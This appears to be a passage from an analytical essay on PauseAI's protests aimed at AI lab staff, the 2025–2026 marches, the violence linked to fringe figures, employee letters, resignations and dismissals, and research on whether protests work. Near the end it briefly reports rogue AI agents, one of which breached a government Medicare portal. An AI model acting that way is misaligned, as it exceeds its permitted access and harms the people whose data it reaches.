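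David Kasten, who works on AI safety, complained that Elmore had compared him to a defender of slavery because of a post about the labs, which he had meant as a joke. Another commenter had also taken the post literally and did not blame her for doing so. If she misjudged Kasten, the remedy is to check before accusing people. PauseAI could have demanded that without forbidding all judgements of character.

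### The quarrel over trials

In the same argument, one critic called Elmore's talk of Nuremberg a demand for indirect state violence and warned that it would end useful cooperation. Safety researchers at the labs publish findings that campaigners can show to politicians, and they may be less willing to help a movement that plans to prosecute them. Habryka answered that he wanted trials too. He said civilised societies use courts instead of violence, and that most people would expect the authorities to prosecute anyone who built a doomsday machine.

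Others pointed out that the US Constitution forbids punishing people under laws passed after they acted. Habryka said he did not want to do that. He wanted prosecutors to use existing offences, such as reckless endangerment, and legislators to pass new laws for the future. His position is reasonable, but it differs from Elmore's. She chose the Nuremberg comparison because the defendants there had broken no existing law, and she told Shapira that trying AI developers would take "a new kind of crime against humanity".

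Another objection was strategic. Writers on conflict such as Thomas Schelling advise leaving an opponent a way out, since people who expect ruin if they lose will keep fighting. Habryka thought a fair trial was a way out, but an engineer deciding whether to resign would probably not find that very reassuring.

### Does a harsh wing help the moderates?

Some of Elmore's defenders appeal to the radical flank effect, the idea that a movement's harsher wing changes how people respond to its moderate wing. Shapira said her attacks gave him and others permission to go further than they otherwise would. PauseAI US similarly expects its main demand to have most of its impact by making milder safety measures easier to achieve.

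Research partly supports this. Psychologists have found in experiments that extreme protest, including inflammatory rhetoric, attracts publicity but lowers support for the movement that uses it. Other experiments suggest that a radical group can make a moderate group in the same movement more popular by comparison. These experiments tested the general public, mostly on causes such as climate change and animal rights, so they are weak evidence of how an AI researcher reacts to being called a sellout by name. A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* doubted that lessons from the climate movement apply to AI at all, because scientists do not agree about AI risk as they do about the climate. There seems to be no public example of a lab employee resigning because Elmore condemned them.

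The comparison can only help the moderates if people can tell the two groups apart. One British supporter had hesitated to join PauseAI's UK chapter, assuming that PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. The disendorsement may prevent some of this confusion, but few people outside the movement will have read it, and both groups still had PauseAI in their names. Yudkowsky said he would probably change the name if he were in PauseAI's place.

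## Larger protests, and employees who spoke out, 2025–2026

While Elmore was telling lab employees to quit, PauseAI's British chapter returned to Google DeepMind's London office. On 30 June 2025, after a training conference for PauseAI volunteers, about 60 people held a mock trial of the company outside its building in King's Cross. They accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that it and other AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. One promise was to explain how outsiders, such as governments, take part in assessing a model's risks. The protesters said Google had not done this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had released in March.

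In August the chapter repeated the charge in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and more than 60 British politicians signed it. TIME, which broke the story, established that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had not had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. The company told TIME it was keeping its commitments. A couple of months later it gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI's British organisers claim part of the credit. The timing fits, but the politicians' signatures and the TIME article are likelier causes than the picket. No DeepMind employee seems to have publicly responded to the picket.

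The chapter's next big London protest was a march through King's Cross at the end of February 2026, past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI already causes. PauseAI counted around 300 marchers, while Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* gave the organisers' figure as up to 500. PauseAI said the two groups turned out in equal numbers, which would mean about 150 people came for its own cause. That is two and a half times the crowd eight months earlier, roughly in line with the chapter's claim that attendance doubles every seven months.

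### Who organised the San Francisco protests

In San Francisco, where Elmore had led the early office protests, groups other than PauseAI took over. In early March 2026, QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, organised a protest at OpenAI against the company's new deal with the Pentagon. About three dozen people gathered, chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked it on the street. Platformer's reporter watched a handful of people, apparently employees, walk in and out while "studiously avoiding eye contact". This is one of the few published observations of how lab staff react to a call to resign.

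On 21 March a larger group met outside Anthropic and went on to OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Stop the AI Race, led by the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, organised the protest. Campbell (2026) reported in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* that the group wanted each lab's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing if all the other labs did. Trazzi (2026) said in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that the march was a response to Anthropic dropping a commitment to pause from its safety policy. He listed people representing PauseAI among the coalition, and Elmore gave a speech, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

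Stop the AI Race also ran the 11 July march from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with 13 groups taking part. Trazzi expected about 200 people. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) put the turnout in the hundreds. Hunter also photographed a giant orange "PAUSE AI" banner below OpenAI's headquarters. PauseAI's supporters were clearly there, although PauseAI did not run the march.

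The October protest had even less to do with PauseAI. On the 20th, about two dozen people rallied at OpenAI as part of a walkout in 50 American cities. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) attributed the walkout to Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate, civil rights and union leaders had launched in August. The signs were about data centres and the power of big technology companies, and the main demand was for Congress to act.

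On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Around noon dozens of them sat or stood in the doorway, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Private security could not persuade them to leave, and the police arrested four people at about 2:30 pm. Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026) identified the demonstrators who stayed after the arrests as members of Stop AI, a civil disobedience group. One of the four people arrested was Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, though the group had said in April that it removed him in 2025. It is less clear who organised the wider rally, where many speakers had no connection with Stop AI. By early December, Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike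 outside the same building, according to Pho's *Is the AI safety movement ready for drastic measures?* (2026).

The only documented protests PauseAI has joined outside Anthropic are therefore marches that Trazzi's group organised. In November 2025, WIRED included Pause AI among the groups that had protested at labs "including OpenAI and Anthropic", but didn't say which group went where. There seems to be no good record of an Anthropic protest that PauseAI or PauseAI US ran itself.

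Both of Trazzi's marches took place on Saturdays, when fewer employees would have been at work. That suited a demand addressed to chief executives and journalists. Stop the AI Race later planned a Thursday morning march from OpenAI to Anthropic and City Hall, and invited AI company employees to join. Trazzi wanted them to help ask the city to declare an emergency and enforce a pause. Employees could join without resigning or admitting wrongdoing, so he was asking much less of them than Elmore did.

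### Threats, an attack and the rules for protesters

PauseAI US and Stop AI have both had to explain their shared history to the police and the press. Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner were involved in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI. They wanted to break the law, for example by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors, and Elmore told Fortune that she "kicked them out".

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside after a caller told the police that a man was making threats and meant to harm people near the company's offices. WIRED reported that OpenAI sent staff three pictures of the man, Kirchner, and told them to remove their badges when they went out and not to wear clothes with the company's logo. Stop AI said he had renounced nonviolence and had assaulted a member who would not give him access to the group's funds. The group expelled him, told the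 police and alerted the labs' security teams, but said it knew of no specific threat. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

PauseAI US responded by publicly describing its rules, and summed up its purpose as "to deliver a moral message, never a threat". Volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers consult the authorities and the building's security before a protest. They check every sign and reject any that could suggest violence, even by accident, such as one with a picture of blood. They also forbid figurative language that someone could take as a threat, and assign a volunteer to keep the sidewalk clear.

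In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Over two years he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. In one, from December 2025, he wrote "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence. He had also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting there after someone told him it would.

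Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore told Fortune that the Discord server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise, and that he had never got far enough to have a role. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of both groups, objected that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody mentions violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping together people who want a pause and people who want to destroy machines. He added that ignoring their concerns can make extremism worse. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said protest gives people "something other than violence to do".

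Thirty-four messages do not show that PauseAI caused the attack, and most people who believe AI could kill everyone never hurt anybody. Weiss-Blatt's worry is still reasonable, because a group that tells thousands of strangers their lives are at stake cannot vet them all, even if it carefully checks the signs at its protests.

The practical damage to campaigns aimed at staff is probably greatest at the office door. In 2023 PauseAI's volunteers could offer a DeepMind engineer a brownie. Engineers whose employers have told them to hide their badges have good reason to walk past anyone with a placard, and few will stop to find out whether that person is from PauseAI, PauseAI US or Stop AI. Blocking a doorway makes this worse, because employees then see the campaign as a security problem. PauseAI US's rules on signs and sidewalks make sense for this reason. But Elmore's later prediction of jail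 for lab employees is hard to reconcile with the promise never to deliver a threat, even though she meant trials and not violence.

### The July letter and Coxon's resignation

Lab employees began to speak out in larger numbers in 2026. In July, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" gathered over 1,100 signatures. It asked for tools that would make it possible to slow AI development, but not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

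Employees take little risk by signing a letter their employer has endorsed, so the number of signatures doesn't indicate how many would defy their company. The request was also much weaker than PauseAI's. But an enforceable pause would need something like these tools, since no government or lab will stop for long unless it can check that its rivals have stopped too. The letter is also close to PauseAI's old advice that AI workers ask their managers for an institutional position.

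Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, went much further, resigning publicly in September and accusing AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). None of Coxon's equity had vested, and two months later Anthropic went public in the largest share offering ever. Resigning therefore probably cost Coxon a good deal of money, which makes the warning hard to dismiss as self-interested. Coxon's resignation, public explanation and later speech at the November protest were also close to what Elmore had been asking for.

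Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whom Elmore had criticised for staying, agreed with part of Coxon's warning but again chose to stay. He and Coxon had similar information about the company but drew opposite conclusions about their jobs. Their disagreement must involve what each could achieve inside Anthropic, and not only whether AI is dangerous.

### Speaking out without leaving

Hubinger's choice raises the question of whether safety researchers should publicly criticise the industry while still working in it. The case for doing so is strong. Elmore's most convincing complaint against lab employees was their silence, and employees can speak out without resigning. Those who stay also keep learning what the company is doing and can warn people more than once, whereas a former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date.

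But employees can rarely publish the evidence behind a warning, because confidentiality rules cover the test results and internal arguments that outsiders would need to judge it. Often they can only make a general statement of worry, which is open to Elmore's objection that the public doubts warnings from people on a lab's payroll. The company may also cite its outspoken staff as proof of its openness without changing anything.

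Speaking out also carries a risk for the employee. In June 2024 a group made up mostly of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked labs not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns about risk, and to let them take those concerns to regulators and independent experts. Several of the current employees signed anonymously.

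OpenAI gave employees another reason to be cautious on 9 October 2026, when it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. They disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, even though talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

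Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company may have a legitimate reason to control sensitive information, and may also use such a rule against people it finds inconvenient. The effect on colleagues is the same either way. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably avoid saying even what is allowed.

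Employees who speak out while keeping their jobs therefore add the most when they say something their employer would not have said. Publicly agreeing with a colleague who has just resigned in protest comes closer to that than signing a letter management has endorsed. Shapira's idea of negotiating the right to speak before taking a job would also help, although after October a candidate would want the terms to cover speaking to outside evaluators as well as the press.

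### Did the protests influence them?

No signatory of the July letter, and none of the four researchers who left, appears to have credited PauseAI or any other protest. Only Coxon has a visible link to the protests, but Coxon spoke outside Anthropic in November, after resigning in September, so that link doesn't suggest the protests led to the resignation. The protests may have influenced people who didn't mention it or didn't realize it, but there is better evidence for other causes.

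The most obvious is what the models were doing. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent breached an Australian government portal holding Medicare data. Most of the cases happened just before the July letter, and staff could have known about them before the public, which learned of some only months later.

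Employees could also see AI taking over their own work. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The November protest mainly targeted recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. KQED quoted Anthropic's warning that this could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for."

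Military contracts also caused unrest. In a leaked memo quoted by Platformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms mainly because it "cared about placating employees". Amodei was attacking a rival and later apologised for the tone, so his claim is poor evidence about OpenAI, but it suggests that the head of a leading lab thinks staff opinion can affect a company's decisions. If he is right, persuading employees is a sensible aim for a campaign, whether or not PauseAI has managed it.

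Controlled studies of protest offer little help here because they measure other outcomes, such as voting. Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism, reviewed the research in *Do Protests Work?* (2025) and gave the most weight to natural experiments, in which chance decides where a protest is large. Several of these compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with similar places where it stayed dry, because rain keeps people at home but has nothing to do with their politics. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues did this for the conservative Tea Party rallies of April 2009 in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). Places with good weather had larger rallies, and more of their residents voted Republican the following year. Each extra protester brought in well over one extra Republican vote.

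In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats, whose leaders had backed civil rights laws, while violent protests in 1968 probably pushed white voters towards the Republicans. This supports PauseAI's insistence on nonviolence, at least as a way of winning public support.

Like the radical flank experiments, these studies covered the general public. A lab researcher who acts on the protesters' arguments may lose a salary, shares and friends, while a voter gives up nothing by changing a vote. The protests that economists study also took place in hundreds of towns, enough to compare wet places with dry ones, whereas the leading AI labs have only a few main offices.

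A better test would be to survey staff before and after a protest and compare them with staff at an office where nobody protested. The labs are unlikely to allow this. Even if they did, the results would be hard to interpret, because organisers time their protests to the news, and the news could equally explain any change in employees' views. QuitGPT protested at OpenAI just after the Pentagon deal, and the November protest at Anthropic took place on the day the company's shares went on sale.
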